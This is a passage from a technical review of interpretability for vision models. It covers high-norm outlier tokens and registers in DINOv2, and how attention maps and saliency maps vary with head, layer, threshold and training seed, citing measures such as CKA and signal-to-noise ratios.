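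These results show that attention coincides with objects far more often in self-supervised models than in the supervised one. Caron and colleagues did not test whether the output depends on the patches with high attention. The mask leaves out patches that hold 40% of the attention, and a last-layer map does not show the information that the [CLS] vector collected in the 11 earlier layers.

### Bright patches in empty background

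DINOv2 has better features than DINO for most purposes, but it did surprisingly badly with LOST, a method for finding objects without labels. LOST compares the vectors of all the patches in an image and starts from the patch that resembles the fewest others, on the assumption that an object covers less area than its background. It then adds similar patches and draws a box around them. The box was correct in 61.9% of the images in PASCAL VOC 2007 with DINO, but in only 35.3% with DINOv2.

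In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to a few patches that were extremely bright in the attention maps and usually lay in uniform background. The output vectors of these patches were roughly ten times as long as those of ordinary patches. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch vectors had a norm (length) between 0 and 100 at the output, but 2.37% had a norm above 150.

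The outliers separated from the other patches around layer 15 of 40, and only after about a third of the training. Of six sizes of DINOv2, from Tiny to giant, only the three largest had them. Other factors matter too, because Darcet and colleagues also found outliers in Base-size versions of DeiT III, a supervised transformer, and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. They found none in the original DINO, and MAE's feature maps had no artefacts either. They suspect this is because MAE's loss applies only to patches and doesn't require a summary of the whole image.

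To find out what the outliers contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens from the largest DINOv2 model.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | Outlier patch | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's position (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | not given |
| The patch's pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.4 | 25.2 | not given |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
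| Model of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

An outlier token therefore has little information about its own patch and a lot about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues also compared each patch with its four neighbours at the start of the network and found that outliers tended to be patches that closely resembled their neighbours. They concluded that large, sufficiently trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process global information.

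This makes an attention map easy to misread. If the model reuses a patch of blurred river in the kingfisher photograph, the map will have a bright spot on the water. Someone checking the model for faults would suspect that it identifies kingfishers by their habitat, but the token under that spot may mostly contain information about the bird.

The positions of the bright patches even depend on a software detail. The original DINOv2 code resized the position vectors without smoothing, and the outliers fell in vertical stripes across the image grid. At some positions, more than 20% of tokens were outliers. The stripes disappeared when Darcet and colleagues corrected the resizing.

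### Registers

Darcet and colleagues reasoned that a model would not store global information in patch tokens if it had other tokens to store it in. They added registers, which are extra tokens that have a learned starting value and don't correspond to any part of the image. Registers take part in attention like any other token, and the model discards them at the output. They then trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT III from scratch with and without registers.

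The high norms moved from the patches to the registers. A probe for aircraft types reached 71.1% accuracy on a register, close to the 73.3% on outlier patches in the same kind of model without registers. The ordinary patches kept about the same local information. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, but the team used four, which add less than 2% to the computation. LOST's success rate with DINOv2 rose from 35.3% to 55.4%, still below its rate with the original DINO. With OpenCLIP, it fell from 38.8% to 37.1%.

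In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main results for the largest DINOv2 model and also found outliers in a Small DeiT III. They argue that bright patches in the attention map are distinct from high-norm tokens. In the Large DINOv2, they found patches with very high attention but unremarkable output norms.

That example may be less of an exception than it seems. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured norms at the output of the last layer, but that layer computes attention from the vectors that enter it. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that the highest norms in the Large DINOv2 drop in the final layer, and they had to use norms from one layer earlier to tell outliers from ordinary patches. The bright patches could therefore have had high norms when the model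 computed the attention.

### Untrained registers

Jiang and colleagues also worked out how the outliers form by tracking patch norms through each layer's attention step and the small network that follows it. In a Base-size OpenCLIP model, the outliers appeared after the small network of layer 6. Fewer than ten of that network's neurons were consistently very active on outlier patches, and they were active at all the outlier positions in an image. Jiang and colleagues call these "register neurons". In the Large DINOv2, the outliers appeared at layer 17, which had fewer than 25 register neurons.

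They tested the role of these neurons by editing them while the model ran. For each register neuron, they took its highest activation anywhere in the image, copied it to a token of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the [CLS] attention moved to the chosen token. This let them arrange the bright patches in the shape of a heart. The same edit on randomly chosen neurons had little effect, even when they copied in the register neurons' high activations.

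This suggested a way to clean up a trained model's attention maps without retraining the model. Jiang and colleagues added one extra token, filled with zeros, and moved the register neurons' activations there. The bright patches disappeared from the attention maps. LOST's success rate with DINOv2 on PASCAL VOC 2007 rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% for the version trained with registers. In *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) use a method between these two approaches, in which a copy of the model with registers learns from the frozen original, without labels.

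The outliers cannot simply be deleted. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero without moving their activations, OpenCLIP's accuracy at matching ImageNet photographs to class names fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. A fixed key and value in every attention head, the same for all images, brought it back to 71.3%. So the model needed something for its tokens to attend to, but for this task the content did not have to come from the image. That is hard to square with the idea that outliers matter because they store global information, at least in OpenCLIP. A probe can read such information from them, but the model may make little use of it. (Experiments that replace the contents of trained registers bear on the same question.)

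Why training produces register neurons in the first place is still unclear.

### How the choice of head, layer and threshold changes the map

A transformer with 24 layers and 16 heads has 384 [CLS] attention maps for every image, so anyone who presents one map has selected it from many. Caron and colleagues used the best head, which can be identified only by comparing the heads with the true outline. Averaging the heads avoids that problem but merges heads that attend to different objects. It also doesn't remove artefacts, because Darcet and colleagues found them in every head of the last layer, though some heads had more than others.

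The advantage of self-supervised models over supervised ones depends on the layer. *Teaching Matters* (2022) applied DINO's 60% threshold to every layer of several models and compared the masks with annotated images. The late layers of supervised and CLIP models did much worse than those of self-supervised models, but the early and middle layers were more comparable. MoCo, MAE and BEiT (another model that learns by predicting hidden patches) could match DINO. *Teaching Matters* also replaced the [CLS] row of the attention matrix with the average of the patches' rows. The resulting masks were generally about as good, and much better in CLIP's final layer. DINO's large lead over a supervised model therefore comes partly from comparing the last layer's [CLS] attention.

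The threshold matters most when there are artefacts, because one bright patch can shrink the mask on the object, even far from the artefact. Suppose a map has 256 patches and one background patch receives 30% of the attention. That patch accounts for half of the 60% that DINO's rule keeps, so the mask can include only 43% of the remaining attention instead of 60%. Another common rule keeps every patch above the average, which is always 0.39% for 256 patches. The other 255 patches now average only 0.27%, so a patch on the object needs about 1.4 times that level to be kept.

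*Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) compared the attention of four publicly available Large models, two of them DINOv2 models, on 4,276 ImageNet photographs. The researchers averaged the [CLS] attention over the heads of the last layer, kept the patches with above-average attention and measured their IoU with annotated objects. Jiang and colleagues had run a similar test on the same photographs and the same two DINOv2 models. The table gives the mean IoU in percent.

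| Model | ImageNet photographs, Nozawa and colleagues | PASCAL VOC, Nozawa and colleagues | ImageNet photographs, Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT III | 38.2 | 38.0 | not tested |
| CLIP | 47.1 | 45.4 | not tested |
| DINOv2 | 52.4 | 52.8 | 38.3 |
| DINOv2 with trained registers | 53.7 | 55.5 | 33.9 |

Both DINOv2 models beat the supervised and text-trained ones, but they were also trained on different images, so the training method may not be the whole reason. The two papers' scores for the same models differ by 14 and 20 points, even though both papers averaged the heads of the last layer. Trained registers raised the IoU slightly in one paper and lowered it in the other, and in each paper the share of correctly labelled pixels moved in the opposite direction to the IoU. Details such as the threshold and the image size probably account for the differences between the papers.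 An untrained register scored 38.9% in Jiang and colleagues' test, about the same as no register.

Nozawa and colleagues also trained their own Large models on ImageNet. These had an IoU of 51.9% without registers and 63.7% with them. Registers remove the bright patches, but their effect on IoU ranges from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 12, depending on the model and the procedure.

### Training attention heads to specialise

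In DINOv2 with registers, most heads of the last layer attend mainly to the centre of the image when averaged over many photographs. Nozawa and colleagues designed a training method to spread out the heads' attention. For each image, it draws a random box and selects the 5 of 16 heads in the student's last layer that attend most to the inside of the box. It sets the other heads to zero and multiplies the selected ones by 16/5 to compensate. The student processes the whole image with only these heads, while the teacher processes a crop of the box. The "inside-focus" loss trains the student to match the teacher's output. For the "outside-focus" loss, the teacher processes the image with the box masked out, and the student keeps the heads that attend most to the area around the box. Each loss has a weight of 0.05, taken from the weight of DINO's usual image-level loss.

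With both losses, the IoU on ImageNet photographs rose from 63.7% to 67.3%. Either loss alone made almost no difference. Individual heads became more concentrated. Their average entropy fell from 0.88 to 0.75, on a scale where perfectly even attention scores 1. The entropy of the average over all heads hardly changed (0.93 to 0.92), so the heads had spread over different regions and together still covered most of the image. Classification accuracy with a nearest-neighbour classifier fell slightly, from 81.7% to 80.3%.

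Registers do not always prevent bright patches. One intermediate model, which used the outside-focus loss alone, had a single very bright patch in the top left corner even though it had four registers.

The method also ties attention to the output more directly than ordinary training does, because the heads that attend to a region must by themselves produce an output that fits that region. Nozawa and colleagues did not test whether the maps are faithful, but one of their experiments comes close to doing so. They searched a collection for images that shared an object with a query image, using either the model's normal output or an output from only the two heads that attended most to the object. Using only those two heads raised the share of correct results on PASCAL VOC from 72.8% to 74.2% in the ordinary DINOv2 model and from 72.4% to 75.8% in the specialised model. A head's attention therefore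 gives some indication of what the head contributes, and a better one after this training, though the effects are modest.

### Whether a cleaner map is more faithful

The overlap scores cannot settle this question, because they measure agreement with a human outline. If a classifier recognises kingfishers by the water, a faithful map would be bright on the water and score badly. The scores also don't reliably indicate the quality of a model's features. In Nozawa and colleagues' experiments, the Base-size DINOv2 had better attention masks than the Large one (68.3% against 63.7%), but a segmentation model trained on patch features did better with the Large model's features.

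Models trained with registers have new weights, so their clean maps are not evidence about the older model. Jiang and colleagues' untrained register is a better test case because it leaves the weights unchanged. Adding it changed DINOv2's attention maps from spotty to clean, while a linear probe kept its ImageNet accuracy of 86.3%. The clean map is less likely to mislead, because the bright spots could make people think that a patch of empty background had influenced the result. But the [CLS] token did attend to the patches under those spots, and OpenCLIP's drop in accuracy showed that the outliers were part of the computation.

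Clean maps also usually omit the attention that goes to registers. Jiang and colleagues found that the added register takes over the [CLS] attention that used to go to the outliers. Because the maps usually show only patches, any information that reaches the [CLS] token through the register has no location to display. It would help to publish the share of attention that goes to the registers alongside such maps.

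The clearest evidence that high attention to a patch need not mean reliance on it comes from an experiment that Jiang and colleagues designed for another purpose. CLIP can misclassify an object that has a different object's name written on it. The writing misled CLIP on 50.5% of about 1,000 such images. When Jiang and colleagues used the register neurons to move the outliers onto the patches with the writing, the rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the writing in the image. In their other experiments, the [CLS] attention followed the outliers to their new positions. If it did so here too, the attention map would have been brightest on the writing after the writing had lost most of its effect on the output.

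## Agreement of representations and maps across training seeds

The maps of DINO and DINOv2 described so far came from individual released models. Training the same architecture on the same images with another seed produces a network with different weights and, usually, almost the same accuracy. If the new network's maps highlight other regions, the original maps may still explain the original network correctly, but they are poor evidence for claims about DINO as a method or about what distinguishes a kingfisher from a heron.

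Researchers have measured seed consistency for maps and for whole representations, meaning all the vectors that a layer produces for a set of images. (Matching single features between runs, such as those of sparse autoencoders, is a separate problem.)

### Centred kernel alignment

The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two units together with their weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Unit 1 of run A therefore can't be meaningfully compared with unit 1 of run B, so many measures instead compare which images each run represents as similar.

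Suppose both runs process the same m images. Let X be run A's matrix, with one row per image and one column per unit, and let Y be the same for run B. Then XXᵀ is an m × m table of dot products, in which a large entry means that run A represents two images similarly. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well the two runs' tables agree. Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, use the linear version:

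K = HXXᵀH and L = HYYᵀH, with H = I − (1/m)11ᵀ

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

Multiplying by H subtracts the average representation across images from each image's representation. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two centered tables, which equals 1 when they are proportional. If run B is a rotated copy of run A, so that Y = XR with RRᵀ = I, then YYᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ and CKA is exactly 1. Stretching some directions more than others lowers CKA.

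CKA gives most of its weight to the few directions along which the vectors vary most. Let λᵢ be the variance along the i-th principal component (the directions of greatest variance, in order). If one deletes all but the first k components of X and compares the result with the original, the formula reduces to

CKA = √( Σᵢ≤ₖ λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ² )

CKA squares the variance of each component, so components with small variance barely affect it. If a representation has one component of variance 10 and a hundred of variance 0.1, deleting the hundred small ones removes half of the total variance, but the CKA between the original and reduced representations is still 0.995. If one of those small components encodes the kingfisher's beak, two runs can represent the beak completely differently and still have a CKA close to 1.

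Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same weakness in BERT, a language model. They deleted principal components from its last layer, starting with the smallest, until the change measured by CKA exceeded the ordinary difference between two seeds. This took 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe for whether a film review is positive had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

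Other measures have different faults. One variant of canonical correlation analysis, which looks for the most strongly correlated pairs of directions in two representations, detected the damage after about 55% of the components had gone. But it also rated layer 7 of one BERT model as further from layer 7 of another seed than from every other layer of its own network. Ding and colleagues had the most consistent results with the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

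min over rotations R of ‖B − RA‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2‖ABᵀ‖∗

Here A and B hold one column per input, and ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. This measure detected the damage only after about 85% of the components were removed, so it is only moderately sensitive. Whether two seeds appear to learn the same thing can therefore depend on the measure, and a single CKA value is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the value for an untrained network.

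### Similarity of self-supervised runs and methods

Grigg and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on small photographs (CIFAR-10) with SimCLR, a contrastive method, and with labels, using three random starts for each. Across starts, the SimCLR networks had the same pattern of similarities between layers that earlier work had found in supervised networks. SimCLR and supervised networks resembled each other through most of their depth but diverged quickly in the last few layers, where each fits its own objective.

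Two papers from 2022 reach different conclusions about how similar self-supervised methods are to one another. *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised* (Gwilliam and Shrivastava, 2022) compared released ResNet-50 models from six methods on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The early and middle layers were fairly similar, but the final layers differed substantially. DeepCluster v2, a clustering method, was closer to the supervised network than MoCo v2 was to Barlow Twins, which trains the entries of its output vector to be uncorrelated. Linear classifiers on the self-supervised features were all correct for 58% of the photographs and all wrong for 16%. For the remaining 26%, whether the classifier was correct depended on the method.

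Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Duality Between Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, found high CKA both within and between methods. They had a theoretical reason to expect this. Let Z be the matrix of output vectors for a batch, with one column per image and one row per entry of the vector. A contrastive loss pushes different images apart, so it penalises the off-diagonal entries of ZᵀZ. Methods like Barlow Twins and VICReg make the entries of the vector uncorrelated, so they penalise the off-diagonal entries of ZZᵀ. Garrido and colleagues write the two penalties as sums of squares, L_c and L_nc, and prove that

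L_nc + Σⱼ ‖row j of Z‖⁴ = L_c + Σᵢ ‖column i of Z‖⁴

The identity holds because ZᵀZ and ZZᵀ have the same sum of squared entries. The two kinds of loss therefore differ only through the lengths of the rows and columns. Most methods already normalise one or the other.

Garrido and colleagues trained SimCLR, VICReg and two hybrids with the same image augmentations, and compared three equally accurate runs of each. They attribute the conflicting result to the fact that Gwilliam and Shrivastava used models with different augmentations and different projectors (the small networks between the representation and the loss during training). Gwilliam and Shrivastava's experiments support this explanation. SwAV with its usual batch size and cropping was closer to DeepCluster with the same settings than to SwAV with small batches. By contrast, SimCLR models trained for 100 to 1,000 epochs stayed close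 to one another, although their accuracy differed by several points.

The training recipe can therefore matter more than the method, and a feature attributed to SwAV may come from the batch size. Neither paper isolates the effect of the seed. Garrido and colleagues' three runs of each method also differ in the size of the output vector, and Gwilliam and Shrivastava did not repeat any run with only the seed changed. Even when CKA is high, two representations can differ in their smaller components, which might well encode the fine details of a bird.

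Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compared pairs of models by breaking each model's activations on image patches into ten concepts per class, then testing how well a sparse linear regression on the other model's activations could predict the strength of each concept. Two ResNet-18 networks trained on bird photographs from different seeds had highly similar concepts. Leaving all 169 classes of waterbirds out of the training data made the concepts only slightly less similar. Adding photographs of cars reduced the similarity much more, and each network had concepts that the other could not predict.

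Kondapaneni and colleagues also compared a DINO model with an MAE model after fine-tuning both on birds. DINO had a concept for the tail of a blue jay that regression on the MAE features could not reproduce. This might reflect the difference between image-level and patch-level training, but it might also be an accident of either run, since they compared only one model of each kind. Estimating how much of the gap comes from the training methods would require measuring how much two DINO runs differ.

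### When two runs should agree up to a linear map

Research on identifiability asks under what conditions training must recover the same representation every time. The contrastive results treat an image as the product of a few hidden factors s, such as a bird's position, pose and colour, through a process x = g(s). Matthes, Han and Shen (2023), in *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations*, assume that g is smooth and invertible, so that the image determines its factors. They also assume that the two views in a training pair have factors s and s̃ related by

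p(s̃ | s) = Q(s̃) e^(−d(s, s̃)) / Z(s)

where d is a distance, Q can favour some factor values over others, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, a view becomes exponentially less likely as its factors move away from those of the original. The loss must use the same distance d, the representation must have as many dimensions as there are factors, and training must reach the best possible solution.

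Under these conditions, the trained network f reproduces the distances between the hidden factors. Writing h(s) = f(g(s)) for the representation of an image with factors s, the result is d(h(s), h(s̃)) = d(s, s̃). A map that preserves distances in this way has to be affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant. Run A therefore learns h_A = As + a and run B learns h_B = Bs + b, with invertible matrices A and B. Solving the first equation for s and substituting it into the second gives

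h_B = BA⁻¹h_A + (b − BA⁻¹a)

so the two runs agree up to an affine map, even though neither has seen the factors.

Whether individual units also agree depends on the distance d used in the loss. If d is the sum of squared differences, as for Gaussian noise, rotating the factors leaves every distance unchanged, and therefore the loss too. Matthes and colleagues prove that with other powers of the differences (|sᵢ − s̃ᵢ|, for instance), only the order, sign and scale of the units remain arbitrary. In their tests on artificial data with ten factors, the usual contrastive loss recovered factors whose correlation with the true ones averaged 97% to nearly 100% when the assumptions held in their simplest form. With factors arranged in a grid of cubes, the average was only 82% in one setting, with a standard deviation of 7 points over two seeds.

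Training on photographs violates nearly all of these assumptions. A random crop of the kingfisher photograph may contain only river, so the crop doesn't determine the factors of the original. Nobody knows the distance that describes random cropping and recolouring. Matthes and colleagues call this a strong restriction, although they report satisfactory results in some cases that violate it. Recolouring also makes the two views' colours partly unrelated. Gwilliam and Shrivastava found that self-supervised networks become insensitive to colour changes, which makes it harder for them to tell birds apart. A training objective that removes a factor such as colour can't guarantee that two runs represent it in the same way.

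The guarantee also applies to the vectors that enter the loss, while users generally discard the projector and take the vectors before it. And the theorem covers four contrastive losses. It does not cover DINO's matching of student and teacher, or MAE's reconstruction of pixels. (Guarantees for attribution maps need further conditions on the training objective.)

Researchers can come closer to meeting the assumptions when they can design the pairs. *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis* (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2022) presents CEBRA, a contrastive method for recordings of brain activity that pairs moments close in time or in behaviour, such as a rat's position on a track. To measure agreement between embeddings, Schneider and colleagues fitted a linear regression from one to another and reported R², the share of variance explained. CEBRA's embeddings agreed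 better across repeated runs and across animals than those of the competing methods. The same test would suit image models, with one set of images for fitting the regression and another for scoring it.

### Which explanations survive a rotation

Suppose that two runs do agree perfectly, up to a rotation. Run A represents a picture with two pixels as h = (x₁, x₂). Run B has the same features rotated by 45 degrees:

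h′ = (0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂, 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂)

with 0.71 standing for 1/√2. CKA between the runs is 1, and any property that a linear probe can read from one it can read from the other.

The gradient of unit 1 is (1, 0) in run A and (0.71, −0.71) in run B. The saliency map from run A marks only the left pixel, while the map from run B marks both pixels with equal strength, so they would look equally bright in an overlay that ignores sign. Someone who names units by their maps would describe the two runs as different networks.

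Now let a classifier on run A compute y = x₁, using the readout weights (1, 0). The matching weights for run B are (0.71, 0.71), because

0.71(0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂) + 0.71(0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂) = x₁

The gradient of y is (1, 0) in both runs. The same holds for any invertible matrix M with h_B = Mh_A + c. If J_A is the matrix of derivatives of h_A with respect to the pixels, then J_B = MJ_A. The readout weights w_A become w_B = (Mᵀ)⁻¹w_A, and the gradient is

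J_Bᵀw_B = J_AᵀMᵀ(Mᵀ)⁻¹w_A = J_Aᵀw_A

Label-free maps fall in between. Rotating the representation doesn't change the dot product h(x)·h(x̃), which compares an image with itself. But if run B represents the second pixel twice as strongly, so that h′ = (x₁, 2x₂), the dot product becomes x₁x̃₁ + 4x₂x̃₂ and the map shifts towards the second pixel.

| Gradient map of | Runs differ by a rotation | Runs differ by another invertible linear map |
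|---|---|---|
| One unit | changes | changes |
| The dot product of an image's vector with itself | same | usually changes |
| A matched linear readout | same | same |

Probes trained separately on two runs may not match exactly. Under ordinary cross-entropy, they can also differ by an arbitrary shift shared by all the class weights, so comparing maps for the difference between two class scores is safer.

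The argument also applies only to maps that depend solely on the function from pixels to output, such as gradients and Integrated Gradients. Attention maps and Grad-CAM depend on the network's internal computations, which can differ even between networks that compute the same function. The attention heads in a layer are also as interchangeable as its units, so there is no reason to expect head 5 of one DINO run to correspond to head 5 of another. The order of the heads doesn't affect their average, but a map from the "best head" requires a new search in each run.

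Real training runs with different seeds agree only approximately, and a small difference in their outputs can accompany a large difference in their gradients. For example, adding 0.01·sin(100x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by as much as 1. Two classifiers may therefore give almost the same scores to every photograph and have very different gradient maps.

### Initialisation noise in saliency maps

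In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand measured how much maps from different seeds differ in practice. They were interested in using saliency for science. For example, a researcher might train a classifier to predict from a tissue sample how a tumour will respond to treatment, then use its maps to learn which features of the tissue matter. For this purpose, anything in the map that comes from the seed is noise.

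They trained 30 networks of each of three convolutional architectures (VGG19, ResNet18 and ResNet101) on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The networks in a group were about equally good. The ResNet18 networks on Imagenette, for example, all reached between 87.4% and 89.1% accuracy. For each test image, Woerl and colleagues computed the average map μ over the 30 networks and the standard deviation σ at each pixel, and took the ratio of their lengths as the signal-to-noise ratio:

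SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

When the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is below 1, a single network's map contains more variation from training than signal shared across networks. The table gives the average SNR for the eight kinds of map tested. DeepLIFT and SHAP compare the image with reference inputs and divide the change in the score among the pixels. SmoothGrad averages maps over noisy copies of the image, and here those maps come from Integrated Gradients.

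| Method | VGG19, Imagenette | ResNet18, Imagenette | ResNet101, Imagenette | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
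| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 | 1.59 |

If the noise in different runs is independent, the cosine similarity of two runs' maps should be roughly SNR² / (1 + SNR²). This is about 0.25 for gradient maps on ResNet18 and about 0.9 for top-layer Grad-CAM on ResNet101.

The noise included differences coarse enough for a viewer to notice. In one photograph of a golf ball, the regions that two networks highlighted hardly overlapped with the average map. Woerl and colleagues chose such examples by hand for their variability, so they don't show how common such differences are. A second measure, structural similarity, ranked the methods in nearly the same order on four images. The maps were no less noisy for images that the networks classified more confidently.

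Grad-CAM's lead may be smaller than it looks, because standard Grad-CAM maps contain no negative values, and this alone raises the SNR. Gradient maps have both signs, so their SNR is not raised in this way. If every pixel in every run had an independent, uniformly random value between 0 and 1, the average would be 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.29, giving an SNR of 1.7 with no information about location. The ResNet101 value on Imagenette is well above 1.7, but the VGG19 value is below it.

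### Where the noise comes from

Another 30 ResNet18 networks, trained with a slower and more conventional optimiser, also had a gradient SNR below 1 (0.79), so the training method did not explain the low SNR. In a separate comparison, the SNR rose from 0.69 to 0.83 when all the networks had the same starting weights and only the remaining randomness varied, such as the order of the data. The order of the data is therefore enough to move the highlighted regions.

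Architecture had a larger influence. Woerl and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of clothing, 20 for each combination of width and depth. The SNR rose roughly in proportion to the square root of layer width, as expected if many paths through the network average out. Adding layers lowered it, and adding a non-linear step, either ReLU or max-pooling, lowered it most. One-layer linear models had by far the most consistent maps, which fits the fact that their training problem has no separate local minima where different runs could end up.

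Gradient maps passed the randomisation tests because they are highly sensitive to the weights, which also makes them sensitive to differences between seeds. An edge detector would produce identical maps for every seed, and Guided Backpropagation might also be consistent because its maps depend so little on the weights. Consistency across seeds is therefore informative only if the method has first passed a test of whether its maps depend on the model.

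### Averaging maps over several runs

Woerl and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging the maps of many independently trained networks. Averaging keeps the shared signal and divides the noise by the square root of the number of networks, so the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) improves about 5.5 times with 30 networks and about 7 times with 50. By this calculation, the SNR ends up well above 1 for every method they tested.

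For SHAP, the calculation is a little optimistic. Averaging 30 runs of pure noise leaves a vector about 1/√30 as long as the noise, which gives an SNR of 0.18 even with no signal. SHAP's lowest SNR, for VGG19 on CIFAR-10, was 0.25. Removing the contribution of chance reduces this to about 0.17, and averaging 30 networks then raises it to roughly 0.95. The other methods had SNRs far enough above 0.18 that the correction matters little.

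An average map shows what networks trained in this way tend to rely on, which is what someone studying tumours wants to know. A hospital that uses one of the 30 networks still needs that network's own map. Woerl and colleagues similarly argue that SHAP's poor score doesn't make it a bad method, because it may be more specific to the model.

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so averaging the 30 networks' gradient maps gives exactly the gradient map of a classifier that averages their scores. Anyone able to run that ensemble can use its predictions together with its more consistent maps. The same is true of Integrated Gradients, but not of Grad-CAM, which keeps only the positive part of each network's map.

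Averaging also keeps whatever all the runs have in common. If every network recognises kingfishers by the water, the average map from 30 of them will still highlight the water.

### The model's seed and the explainer's seed

Many explanation methods involve randomness, so two maps can differ even when the explained network is the same. LIME and many versions of SHAP draw random samples, and other methods train a small model for each explanation. Woerl and colleagues treated each method as a fixed function of the network and the image, so some of the noise they measured for LIME and SHAP could come from sampling.

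*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the explainer alone contributes to disagreement between seeds. The method explains one class of a frozen vision transformer by sorting small image regions into groups, such as the wheels or windows of a school bus, and giving points to each group that covers enough of the image. The paper ran the explainer with three different seeds on the same supervised transformer. The table compares the regions that counted as evidence for the class under different seeds. The chance level uses the second seed's regions from a different image of the same class.

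| Measure | Beagle | School bus |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap (IoU) of the evidence regions between seeds | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Overlap by chance | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Share of the common region that falls in matching groups | 73% | 87% |
| The same share by chance | 29% | 35% |

The three explainers predicted the transformer's decisions about equally well, with balanced accuracies between 97% and nearly 100%, but they divided the evidence on beagles differently. One had a group for the muzzle that had no counterpart in another, and a third had a group that included specks of grass. A person who saw only the first explainer would probably report that the transformer has a muzzle feature. All three explained the same transformer, so the disagreement must come from the explainers' training, and high fidelity to the transformer's decisions did not prevent it.

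The SEAMS masks also varied between repeated searches on the same network. Running the explainer several times on each of several independently trained models can separate this variation from the effect of the training seed. Agreement between runs on the same model sets a ceiling for agreement between models, and only the drop below that ceiling reflects the training seed.

It also matters whether the models share a pre-training run. Ding and colleagues' collection includes 10 BERT models, each pre-trained with a different seed, and 100 that other researchers had fine-tuned from a single pre-trained model, so those 100 share everything BERT learned before fine-tuning. Similarly, ten classifiers fine-tuned from the released DINO weights could all highlight a kingfisher's beak because one pre-training run happened to produce a beak feature. Their agreement would show that the feature survives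 fine-tuning, but not that DINO produces it reliably.

Testing a claim about DINO or MAE across seeds means changing the seed before pre-training starts, which takes a lot of compute. Each of Garrido and colleagues' ResNet-50 runs took about a day on eight GPUs, even at only 100 epochs. Garrido and colleagues, Grigg and colleagues, and Woerl and colleagues all retrained convolutional networks, while Kondapaneni and colleagues had one pre-trained model each for DINO and MAE. Woerl and colleagues leave vision transformers and attention-based maps to future work. The noise levels they report are a reason to distrust a single DINO map as evidence about the method, but they cannot be assumed to hold for attention, which involves no gradient and could be more or less consistent across seeds.

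## Agreement of individual features across training seeds

Claims about what a network has learned usually concern single features, such as a beak or the shadow under a dog. Measures of whole representations, such as CKA, are too coarse to settle them.

Researchers often take single features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose weights are also initialized randomly. To measure how much the starting weights matter, they keep the network fixed and retrain only the SAE from another seed. Both SAEs then describe the same vectors, so any disagreement comes from the SAEs. This is a narrower test than retraining the network. If a beak feature recurs in every SAE trained on the released DINOv2, it is a reproducible description of that network, but a network from another DINOv2 training run might still lack it.

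### How to match features from two SAEs

The features of an SAE have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 3,071 in the next. The usual solution is to pair them by their directions. If the two SAEs have m features each, with directions dᵢ and d′ⱼ, their agreement is

S = (1/m) · max over π of Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d′_π(i))

where π is a pairing that gives each feature exactly one partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. A score of 1 means that the two sets of directions are identical apart from their order.

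A simpler method matches each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, even if several features share the same neighbour. If run A has two almost identical water features and run B has only one, both of A's features are matched to B's, whereas one-to-one pairing would leave one of them with a poor match. In practice, the two methods mostly produce the same matches.

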